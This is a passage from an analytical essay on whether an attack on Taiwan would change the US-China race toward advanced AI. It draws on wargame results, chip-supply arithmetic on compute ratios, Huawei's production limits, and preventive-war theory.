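These results support the claim that an invasion would hurt the West more than China, but give much less support to the idea that it would decide the race. The facilitators list Taiwan as a recurring theme that "often comes up but is not determinative". Military force mostly played a small part before the end of a game. When a team used it earlier, the action usually involved Taiwan or a naval blockade of China, and was important but not generally a "game changer". Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it. In one typical case,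 China blocked Taiwan's chip exports, American research slowed, and the United States responded in a way that made the world less stable but did not lead to a wider war.

One reason is that teams had other ways to catch up. Spying and cyberattacks were common, and a team short of chips could steal a rival's research near the end. Often more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn, so a lead in computing power did not guarantee victory. These features resemble *AI 2027*, where stolen model weights matter more than anything in Taiwan.

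In quite a few games, the side that was behind still attacked the leader in the last turns to stop it from finishing. The games left Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried that fear about AI could cause a war between the United States and China. The late attacks they describe are often cyberattacks on the leading company, which suggests that players target the AI project itself when time is short.

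### How far to trust the result

"Around a third" is a rough count. The facilitators don't define which games were the most recent, and they had filled in a written report for only 17 of the 43. Each facilitator reviewed the available notes and listed what they remembered, and the group then agreed on common themes in a session led by a fourth colleague who had not run any games. This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it can't produce a reliable frequency.

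The players tended to be young, educated and well off, and most sessions took place in Britain, elsewhere in Europe, in the United States or online. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Such players know a lot about the technology, which should make their research plans more realistic, but they are also likely to think a chip factory is worth a war, and Chinese officials may not.

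The facilitators noticed that participants were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but doubted that confidence made anyone's portrayal accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The participants' portrayal of Xi Jinping deserves at least as much doubt. They tended to treat the Chinese government and its technology company as a single actor and portray China as consistent and careful about AI safety. These may be good guesses, but they are the participants' own.

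The facilitators also had great influence. Two of them might judge the same invasion differently, and their impressions aren't independent because they regularly compared notes. They acknowledge that they pushed stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

The game's rules probably made an invasion more attractive than it would be in reality. Players need research capacity to win, and Taiwan is an obvious place to get it or deny it to a rival. They score for power and money but not for national unity, so they have little reason to take the island except for its chips. A player who invades uses up an action and perhaps loses some points, while Xi would have to consider the deaths, the risk of losing, and what a failed landing might do to his rule. Military war games model the fighting in far more detail, but they usually leave out the AI race.

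Given these limits, the game is good evidence that well-informed people readily think of seizing TSMC when they play China in an AI race, but not that China would do it one time in three. The finding that Taiwan rarely settled the outcome is a little more persuasive, because it went against a tendency in both the players and the rules to treat compute as crucial.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best results came from agreements, made well before the end, in which each side promised to let the other keep its independence and form of government. Without such a promise, the side that was behind saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They list Taiwan among the disputes that could prevent such an agreement, because the agreement might require China to give up a decades-old aim. They don't know whether the danger from AI would be enough to change Beijing's mind.

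## What losing Taiwan's factories would do to each side's compute

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack on Taiwan to hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, and many players of Intelligence Rising acted as if it would. They are probably right about new chips. Whether the attack would change who wins the race depends on how many chips each side already had, how fast it was adding more, and how much longer the race would last.

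### Stock and flow

If Taiwan's fabs stopped tomorrow, American data centers would keep the chips they have but not get the ones they were expecting. A year without new equipment would hurt AI more than most industries because the stock of AI chips grows so quickly. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind *AI 2027*'s numbers, expects the world to have AI chips equivalent to 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 and to make the equivalent of another 60 million in 2027. A country that got no new chips in 2027 would end the year with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

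But the loss builds up gradually. It is zero on the first day of a blockade and stays small for some weeks because finished chips are already on their way to customers.

### A worked example

In AI 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China has 10 percent, a ratio of 7 to 1. TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Suppose China moves against Taiwan that month, as the hawks in Beijing want, and the United States loses 80 percent of its new chips while China loses none. Suppose also that both countries' stocks of compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.25 a year, Dean's average for 2025 to 2027.

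If the American compute stock starts at 70 and the Chinese stock at 10, the ratio is 7 to 1. Normal growth would add 31 percent to each in four months. China's stock grows by the full 31 percent, to 13.1, while the American stock grows by only a fifth of that, to 74.3, which lowers the ratio to 5.7 to 1. Normal growth over a full year would add 125 percent, so on the same assumptions China reaches 22.5 and the United States 87.5, a ratio of 3.9 to 1.

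In general, if *g* is the yearly growth factor, *a* the share of new chips that America loses and *c* the share that China loses, the ratio after *t* years is

7 × [1 + (1 − *a*)(*g*^*t* − 1)] / [1 + (1 − *c*)(*g*^*t* − 1)]

| New chips lost | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 80%, China none | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| US 80%, China half | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| US 80%, China 80% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
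| US 80%, China all | 7.4 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| US 95%, China none | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The growth rate affects the ratio only modestly. Dean's yearly totals imply growth of 2.5 times in 2027, which would lower the one-year ratio from 3.9 to 3.6. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the ratio would be 3.3.

China's own dependence on Taiwan matters more. In *AI 2027*, nearly half of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from smuggled or legally imported chips, most of which TSMC would have made. Assuming that China loses half of its new compute is therefore closer to the scenario than assuming it loses none. That loss would leave the United States with more than five times as much compute as China a year later. If Huawei also needed Taiwanese wafers, as it did in 2025, the attack could widen the American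 lead.

In the first row, China never catches up, however long the war lasts. The United States starts with seven times China's stock and grows at the same rate, so it would normally get seven times as many new chips. After losing 80 percent of them, it still gets 1.4 times as many as China does, so the ratio of the two stocks falls toward 1.4 but stays above it. China overtakes only if the United States loses more than six-sevenths of its new supply, about 86 percent. At 95 percent, China would pass it in just under three years. The few plants outside Taiwan therefore matter more than their small output suggests.

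The lead between projects is also smaller than the 7 to 1 lead between countries. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute, and DeepCent can use nearly all of China's 10 percent. If each keeps its share of its country's chips, OpenBrain's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1 to 1.1 to 1 after a year under the conditions in the first row. In the scenario, Washington can respond by giving OpenBrain other companies' data centers, which would multiply its compute by 2.5, slightly more than a normal year's growth. This one-time transfer would raise OpenBrain's lead to about 2.8 to 1.

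### How early an attack has to come

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months after the hawks make their case. By then, the attack would leave American companies with 19 percent less compute than otherwise. Dean expects the leading company to be using 18 percent of its compute to serve outside customers that summer, so OpenBrain, the leading company in the scenario, could cover nearly the whole shortfall by turning those customers away.

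If it doesn't, the shortfall starts at zero and averages about 10 percent over the four months. If research speeds up in proportion to compute, China's war would delay OpenBrain by roughly two weeks. The delay is about a week if research speed instead rises with the square root of compute, to reflect that progress depends on ideas as well as chips. It is shorter still if finished chips keep arriving for the first two months, since the ratio in December would then be 6.3 to 1.

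The interruption caused by the attack has to last almost fifteen months to cut American compute to half of what it would have been. Superintelligence is due in December 2027, so China would have had to attack by about September 2026. In the scenario, the first discussion of a blockade is in mid-2026, shortly before that deadline, and the second is a year too late. In the real world, the deadline has already passed.

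In a slower takeoff, if superintelligence were still three years away when China attacked in August 2027, the United States would end up with about a quarter of the compute it had expected, and the ratio would be 1.9 to 1. These figures probably overstate the damage, because they assume compute keeps growing 2.25 times a year, which few people expect. Dean thinks a wafer shortage will slow the yearly growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times, before counting improvements in the chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for another scenario, projects that growth in total compute will fall from around 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of limits on lithography machines. Existing chips matter for longer when new ones arrive more slowly, so with growth of 1.5 times a year, the ratio after three years would be 3.1 to 1.

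Even so, an attack in 2027 could hardly affect a superintelligence due that December, but if the race ended in 2030, it could deprive the United States of half or more of its compute.

### Two earlier calculations

The idea that a Taiwan war could delay AGI is older than the current race narratives. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would all have to go right before AI could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. One was avoiding derailment by war, which they gave a 70 percent chance. Their main example was an invasion of Taiwan. They argued that even if an invasion didn't set off a wider war, the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. Multiplying the ten probabilities gave a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

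A war counts as a derailment in that list only if it pushes AGI past 2043, so they were thinking of a delay of years. That was reasonable given their other assumptions. They thought AGI might need an enormous expansion of chipmaking, and gave only a 46 percent chance that the expansion would happen in time. If most of the chips needed for AGI don't exist yet, future production matters far more than existing chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume instead that the decisive research happens on chips already installed. The two works differ on how much a war would matter because their AGI timelines differ.

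In 2025, a reader of *AI 2027* posted a short simulation to estimate how an invasion would affect that scenario. In the simulation, OpenBrain starts in May 2025 with about nine times DeepCent's compute, but DeepCent's compute grows fivefold each year and OpenBrain's only 3.4-fold. An invasion in March or November 2026 cuts the supply of new American chips by a factor of 12 to 18. Each government at some point merges its AI companies, which multiplies the leading project's compute by 2.5.

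The simulation has two versions. In the first, progress depends on the square root of compute, and the United States keeps its lead unless China also steals Agent-2. With the theft, the lead shrinks to eight months if China invades in November and to three months if it invades in March. In the second version, progress is proportional to compute, and the two projects finish at the same time, in late 2028 if the invasion comes in November. The reader concluded that the scenario's slowdown ending would be impossible in that case.

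The simulation's weak point is that it cuts only the American chip supply, although the post begins by saying that an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips. DeepCent keeps growing fivefold a year. The simulation also seems to count much of that growth twice. In Dean's forecast, the share of world compute that China devotes to AGI rises from 2 to 12 percent while the country's total share stays almost flat, so most of the gain over other projects comes from pooling chips China already has. The simulation keeps this growth and then multiplies by 2.5 for the merger. If China's supply were cut too, the two projects would probably not finish level. Both invasion dates have passed without an invasion.

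### What China has at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips, is in China. These figures count chips by location rather than by who uses them, but their ratio is almost exactly the 7 to 1 in the worked example. There is also a large gap between individual sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

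Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The Ascend chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The newest, the 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute. Google's chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

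Huawei is limited by both chip manufacturing and memory supply. SMIC, which manufactures its processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it abroad before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce its own.

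To cope with limited high-bandwidth memory, Huawei plans to make half of its 2026 chips, about 750,000, with ordinary memory, which moves data more slowly. Another 430,000 will use smuggled stacks and what remains of the foreign stockpile, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only the Chinese memory, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September, Huawei brought a new training chip forward by three quarters but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

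China fills part of the gap with foreign chips. Epoch AI estimated, mostly from indictments, news reports and trade records, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

Legal sales of Nvidia chips to China have been erratic. Nvidia's official exports stopped for a time after Washington tightened its rules on the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had meanwhile become China's largest source of AI compute. Nvidia was then preparing to sell the better H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028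 or 2029. Sales on that scale don't appear to have happened. By June, Deng (2026) described Nvidia's retreat in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia slips*, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese chips to take nearly all of the market.

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, and nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that American rules set no limit on such rentals, even of Nvidia's best chips, though the Commerce Department's November rule now restricts some of the overseas data centers involved. A war would leave each side with the chips it already uses, except for these rented ones, because an American cloud company could cut off its Chinese customers in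 an afternoon.

### Redoing the example with real numbers

In the first row of the table, China loses none of its new chips and also more than doubles its stock every year, but these two assumptions conflict. China would lose little in a war if it relied on Huawei and SMIC, but then its stock would grow slowly. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would add about 44 percent to the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the start of the year. China might double its stock by buying and smuggling Nvidia chips, but those come from Taiwan.

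If the United States started with 7.2 times as much compute as China, and American companies then got no new chips at all while China's compute grew 44 percent a year, the United States would still have 5 times as much after one year and 3.5 times as much after two. China would need more than five years to catch up. This estimate leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers, whose chips would help China catch up somewhat sooner. But a third of the chips in Huawei's 2026 plan use foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company may not be able to get again.

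China could produce more compute toward the end of the decade. In the most optimistic case Epoch AI considers, Chinese memory production grows eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The American stock at the end of 2026 is probably around 30 million, so if it stopped growing then, China might match it early in the 2030s. A war that begins in 2029, when China's factories are ready, would therefore threaten the American lead more than one that begins in 2027.

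Compute is also only part of the race, and Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from the chip numbers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year and argued that the American advantage in compute would matter more in the long run, when companies need chips to use AI across the economy. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. That is a small lag given the 7 to 1 gap in compute, and it probably means that Chinese researchers both get a great deal out of each chip and learn a lot from work done elsewhere.

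A war would test whether Chinese labs could keep training large models on Chinese hardware alone. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, China could keep training large models through a war, though with far fewer chips than its rivals.

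Outside AI, losing Taiwan's factories would hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the US economy. The estimate covers the chips in all the products an economy makes and buys, so it is of little use for judging the effect on AI laboratories. But it is evidence against the claim that export controls have left China with nothing to lose in Taiwan.

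### What the United States could make without Taiwan

An American loss of 80 percent may be too optimistic. TSMC "fabricates almost every leading AI chip", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and 94 percent of the graphics processors that the United States imported as of January 2026 came from Taiwan, according to the research firm Chmura. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Taiwan a lower share, 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, presumably because it defines "most advanced" more broadly. For AI chips, the initial loss looks likely to be 90 percent or more.

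TSMC's plant in Arizona is the obvious replacement. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter, welcomes the start of production at one fab there but lists problems with training, permits, workplace culture and suppliers. It says there is "a long road ahead" before the site could stand in for Taiwan. More fabs would not be enough if Arizona's processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, because a blockade would stop them from getting there.

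The United States needs only a small amount from elsewhere, though. Four percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be slightly more than everything Huawei makes. One moderately sized packaging plant outside Taiwan could keep the United States ahead of China in new compute as well as in stock, at least for the first few years. Packaging is probably also easier to move than chipmaking, because it depends less on the hardest lithography. Hendrycks and colleagues call for domestic chipmaking in general, but on these numbers packaging would buy more safety per dollar than another fab.

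Memory would be the least of America's problems, because most of it comes from South Korea. With TSMC's packaging lines shut, the makers there would have more than they could sell, and some might reach China, which is short of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But that comparison assumes Nvidia is still producing. If Nvidia were cut off from Taiwan, Huawei's 11 million H100-equivalents a year would be a serious challenge.

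### Which assumptions have held up

The compute forecasts in *AI 2027* have closely matched later estimates. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million. The scenario gives Huawei 800,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the calendar year. It also puts Chinese chips about three years behind, and the current estimate is three to four years.

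Aschenbrenner was right about the price of Chinese chips but has so far been wrong about the quantity. Huawei's newest chip offers a little under a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, just below his estimate for an earlier Huawei chip. He argued that China could easily afford the difference. But in 2026 China can't get enough memory at any price it has been able to pay, and he had treated its dependence on foreign memory as a secondary worry.

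Hendrycks and colleagues were right that the West would lose a larger share of its new chips than China would. Their claim that this could give China a decisive advantage holds only if a war keeps Taiwan's factories shut for several years, the AGI race is still undecided afterward, and China's chip industry grows much faster than it has so far. All three could happen by the early 2030s, but no current figures support the claim for 2027.

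### Could China run captured fabs?

The calculations so far assume that nobody gets to use Taiwan's factories. In Yitz's story, China invades to capture them, and in some games of Intelligence Rising, China gets them running again. If China could do this, it would gain the supply of new chips that the United States lost, and every ratio in the table would turn against the United States much sooner.

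*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in any shooting war. Even a fab that survived intact would be hard to operate. Its extreme ultraviolet machines need constant maintenance, spare parts and software from ASML, which would stop supporting them and might be able to shut them down remotely.

A fab also uses up specialty chemicals, gases and other materials that mostly come from Japan, the United States and Europe. Stocks on site might last weeks or months. Power is also a problem. Chmura warned of energy and helium shortages on the island in 2026, even without a blockade.

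The staff would be the hardest part to replace. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' skill and in knowledge that few people hold. Some engineers would flee, and an occupying army could order the rest back to work. But getting a leading-edge process to produce a high share of working chips takes thousands of small adjustments, and an unwilling engineer could ruin a batch without anyone being able to prove it.

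Even if the engineers cooperated, China would still need chip designs to manufacture. Nvidia's designs belong to an American company. Huawei designed its current chips for SMIC's process, and adapting them to TSMC's would take time. The finished processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, which China already can't get enough of.

China's most likely gain is knowledge. Its engineers could study the machines and process records, and some TSMC staff might agree to work for them. That could save SMIC years of experiments, but Chinese chip production would improve only slowly. A facilitator in Intelligence Rising who lets the captured plants restart within one two-year turn is being generous to China. Older plants might be easier to keep running, since Chinese companies already operate similar ones. China could probably use the factories of Taiwan's UMC and PSMC, which make many of the simpler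 chips in cars and appliances, but they would not help it in a race to superintelligence.

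## Whether fear of losing the AI race would lead Beijing to attack

On current compute figures, attacking Taiwan in 2027 would probably not win China the AI race. Its leaders might still attack if they believed it would, or if they feared an American victory so much that delaying it at all seemed worth a war. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of when governments make this kind of choice, and it implies that Beijing would have to believe a great deal before attacking.

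### Fighting now to avoid weakness later

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies his answer to superintelligence. It starts with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, they can divide whatever they are arguing about roughly 80 to 20 instead of fighting.

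Such a bargain can fail because each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reasons to bluff. It can also fail because neither trusts the other to keep its word, which political scientists call a commitment problem. According to the post, commitment problems are the greater danger in an AI race, and there is a significant risk of war before one country reaches superintelligence.

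Preventive war is the classic commitment problem. Suppose two countries are equally strong today, but one will soon be able to win nine wars out of ten. The other can expect about half of what is in dispute now and a tenth of it later. If its losses from a war would equal a fifth of the total, fighting now is worth about 30 percent of the total (50 minus 20) and waiting is worth about 10 percent. The rising country would gladly promise to keep sharing equally to avoid a war now. But nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger, and the declining country knows this.

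In an AI race, Washington would have to make the promise. Aschenbrenner proposes a deal in which a victorious America agrees to leave China's internal affairs alone, but China could do little if a later president broke it. A treaty that stopped the American lead from growing would be more believable, because China would not have to rely on American goodwill.

Powell (2006) traced three kinds of conflict to the same mechanism: preventive wars, attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and disputes over something that will itself change the balance of power. His example of the third is Czechoslovakia's fate during the Munich Crisis. Taiwan's chips similarly affect the balance of power, since whichever side gets more of them will be stronger in the next dispute. That makes it hard to settle a crisis by trading access to them.

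The theory applies only to a country that expects to decline. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) note in the Lawfare article *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that rapid military modernization has shifted the balance across the Taiwan Strait in Beijing's favor. A leader who expects this shift to continue has good reason to wait. Fear of losing the AI race would have to convince him that waiting would now weaken China's position.

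### What Beijing would have to believe

Before attacking out of fear of losing the race, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AGI was near and that America would get there well ahead of them. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. In RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University puts it 15 to 30 years away. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect it in the early to mid-2030s but doubt that either country will be far ahead of the other. They think uncertainty about how large a lead is and how long it will last makes drastic action less attractive.

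Beijing would also have to believe that AGI was decisive. Fearon, whose theory explains preventive war, argues in the RAND volume that AGI probably would not be decisive, at least between nuclear powers. To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. China could respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into American cities. He points out that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If he is right, China could still protect its government after losing the AI race.

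If China lost the AI race, it might not be able to take Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AGI would improve conventional weapons, and he guesses that better targeting would mostly help defenders because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. He doesn't apply this to a landing on Taiwan, but an invasion fleet crossing the strait would be very exposed. A Chinese leader who agreed with Fearon could conclude that the chance to take the island by force was disappearing, which would be a reason to invade early even for a leader who didn't care about the chips or who reached superintelligence first.

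Beijing would also have to believe that an attack would help in time. This conflicts with the first belief, because halting chip deliveries can do little if AGI is close. Brundage warns that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel overwhelming pressure to strike first. A government in that position would aim at data centers. Attacking Taiwan makes sense as AI policy only if Beijing is already certain of the danger while AGI is still several years away.

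Finally, less drastic options would have to have failed. Mueller suggests that China might be happy to be a "fast follower", letting Americans do the expensive pioneering work and then copying it and putting it to better use. That strategy would call for more espionage, and an attack that slowed American research would leave China with fewer secrets worth stealing. China can also buy or smuggle chips, build its own, or put pressure on Washington through trade. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite its export controls on rare earth metals and magnets, though they think this leverage may weaken. A treaty is the hardest option to judge. Vaynman and Volpe think AI is a poor subject for traditional arms control, because inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses without seeing secrets that neither country would share.

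A rough calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose the worst outcome for Beijing is that America gains a decisive lead and uses it to end Communist Party rule, and suppose attacking Taiwan would cut the risk of that by 30 percent. The probabilities below are invented.

| Chinese leader | AGI soon, America first | AGI is decisive | America uses it against the Party | Danger if China waits | Danger removed by attacking |
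|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Convinced | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 22% |

If the war had a 15 percent chance of bringing down the Party, through defeat or nuclear escalation, only the convinced leader would start it. Even he would hold back if theft and smuggling could first cut the danger from AI in half, because an attack would then reduce it by only 11 percentage points. He would also hold back if AGI were so close that an attack could remove only a twentieth of the danger. But the undecided leader might try a quarantine if he thought it would work as well as an invasion and had only a 3 percent chance of bringing down the Party. Fear of AI is therefore more likely to lead China to impose a quarantine, which it could call off, than to attempt the landing in Yitz's story.

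This calculation assumes that the leader weighs risks coolly, and frightened governments often don't. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI. The United States has restricted China's chips, as it cut off Japan's oil, but China has more time to try something else. Japan was burning its reserves and would have run out, whereas the chips in Chinese data centers keep working, so China is falling behind in compute but is not about to lose what it has.

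### How likely preventive war is

Rendall and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI program may be impossible. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one attacking the other over research that looks harmless.

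The first reason has weakened. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be the beginning of an intelligence explosion, and officials will find it harder to dismiss one that is visibly happening. They also acknowledge that governments sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's best AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

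Their concern about Taiwan is less direct and more plausible. They expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions, which would make a crisis in the strait more likely to turn into a war. This could happen without China deciding to fight over AI. A collision between two ships might set off the crisis, and each government might then be less willing to back down because it had more to lose.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual plot, in which the losing side attacks. Since America leads, the finding makes an American attack on Chinese AI the greater worry. The finding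 is only partly reassuring about Taiwan, because a Chinese government that expected such an attack would have another reason to act first.

The experts also disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. In the RAND volume, Kreps argues that it is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more open development could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners and leaves diplomats no time to prepare. For Taiwan, slow progress toward AGI looks worse in one respect, because it would give Beijing more time to benefit from attacking the chip supply.

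Mueller adds that, however fast AI advances, deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Governments are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and he sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well for AI unless leaders come to think AI has made the world much more dangerous.

### How talk of a race could make Taiwan a target

If beliefs matter this much, American speeches and essays could affect the risk of war. Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that this is already happening.

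In their account, American technology executives convinced many policymakers that AGI might arrive within a few years and could be decisive. Washington then weakened the silicon shield with export controls, while Americans still depended on Taiwan's factories and said publicly that the country with the best AI would dominate the other. A Chinese leader who took this seriously might see an attack as a way to both achieve unification and level the AI race.

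Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the opportunity will shrink as TSMC expands in Arizona, but they doubt the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The years until then include the PLA's 2027 readiness target, a Party Congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

Those dates would make an AI motive hard to detect. If China moved against Taiwan in 2028, historians could explain it by the elections, the Party Congress or the army's new abilities without mentioning AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the most important consideration, with AI as an additional incentive.

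They also give reasons why their warning may not come true. Xi has a fragile economy to worry about, and his government may think that AGI is hype. Chinese officials have some grounds for thinking so, since American companies need investors and benefit from dramatic forecasts. Washington has also eased the pressure since the article appeared in August 2025 by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the US government isn't racing consistently.

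Talk of winning the AI race has continued, though. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg recommends actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". They think China may feel compelled to race if this rhetoric takes hold. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an anxious rival, but he admits that the US government has less influence over the message than companies trying to attract investment. *Situational Awareness* and many other race narratives do what he advises against.

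### Whether Chinese leaders see a decisive race

There is little public evidence that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. According to Rendall and colleagues, China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were, and neither country shows the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, so this may be changing.

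Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe heavy Chinese spending on AI companies, chips and data centers, and a military that is working AI into its autonomous weapons, planning and battlefield simulations. But the government appears to care most about putting AI to use, for example in robotics, and Chinese researchers are also exploring routes to advanced AI that don't rely on large language models. These priorities fit Mueller's fast follower better than they fit the General Secretary of *AI 2027*, who by mid-2026 has committed to catching up with OpenBrain.

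Public behavior can't prove what Xi thinks in private. A government secretly afraid of American AGI would have good reason to look calm while it built up its own chip industry, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress how hard it is to see into the Chinese system. But a fear strong and specific enough to motivate preventive war should eventually show in budgets, secrecy rules and diplomatic demands, as it does in the narratives.

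The Chinese reception of *AI 2027* is another small clue. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a 2025 blog post, examines nine news articles, videos, blog posts and forum discussions, most of them from the first few days after the scenario came out. Many left out China, DeepCent and the race. One article, which ran on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline that omitted every Chinese event. The video site Bilibili carried 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors, but not the later part about the race with China.

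Most of these items reached few people. The most faithful summary, which presented the scenario as science fiction and even mentioned Taiwan, had 24 views two weeks later. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with about 155,000 views. Some users there took the forecast seriously, while others called it half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. Many complained that it was biased against China, and some responded that the government should "reunite with Taiwan" or be tougher on the United States. This is a small example of what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear, that an American story about a race will make Chinese readers more hostile. But the users were reacting to an insult and showed no sign of wanting Taiwan for its chips.

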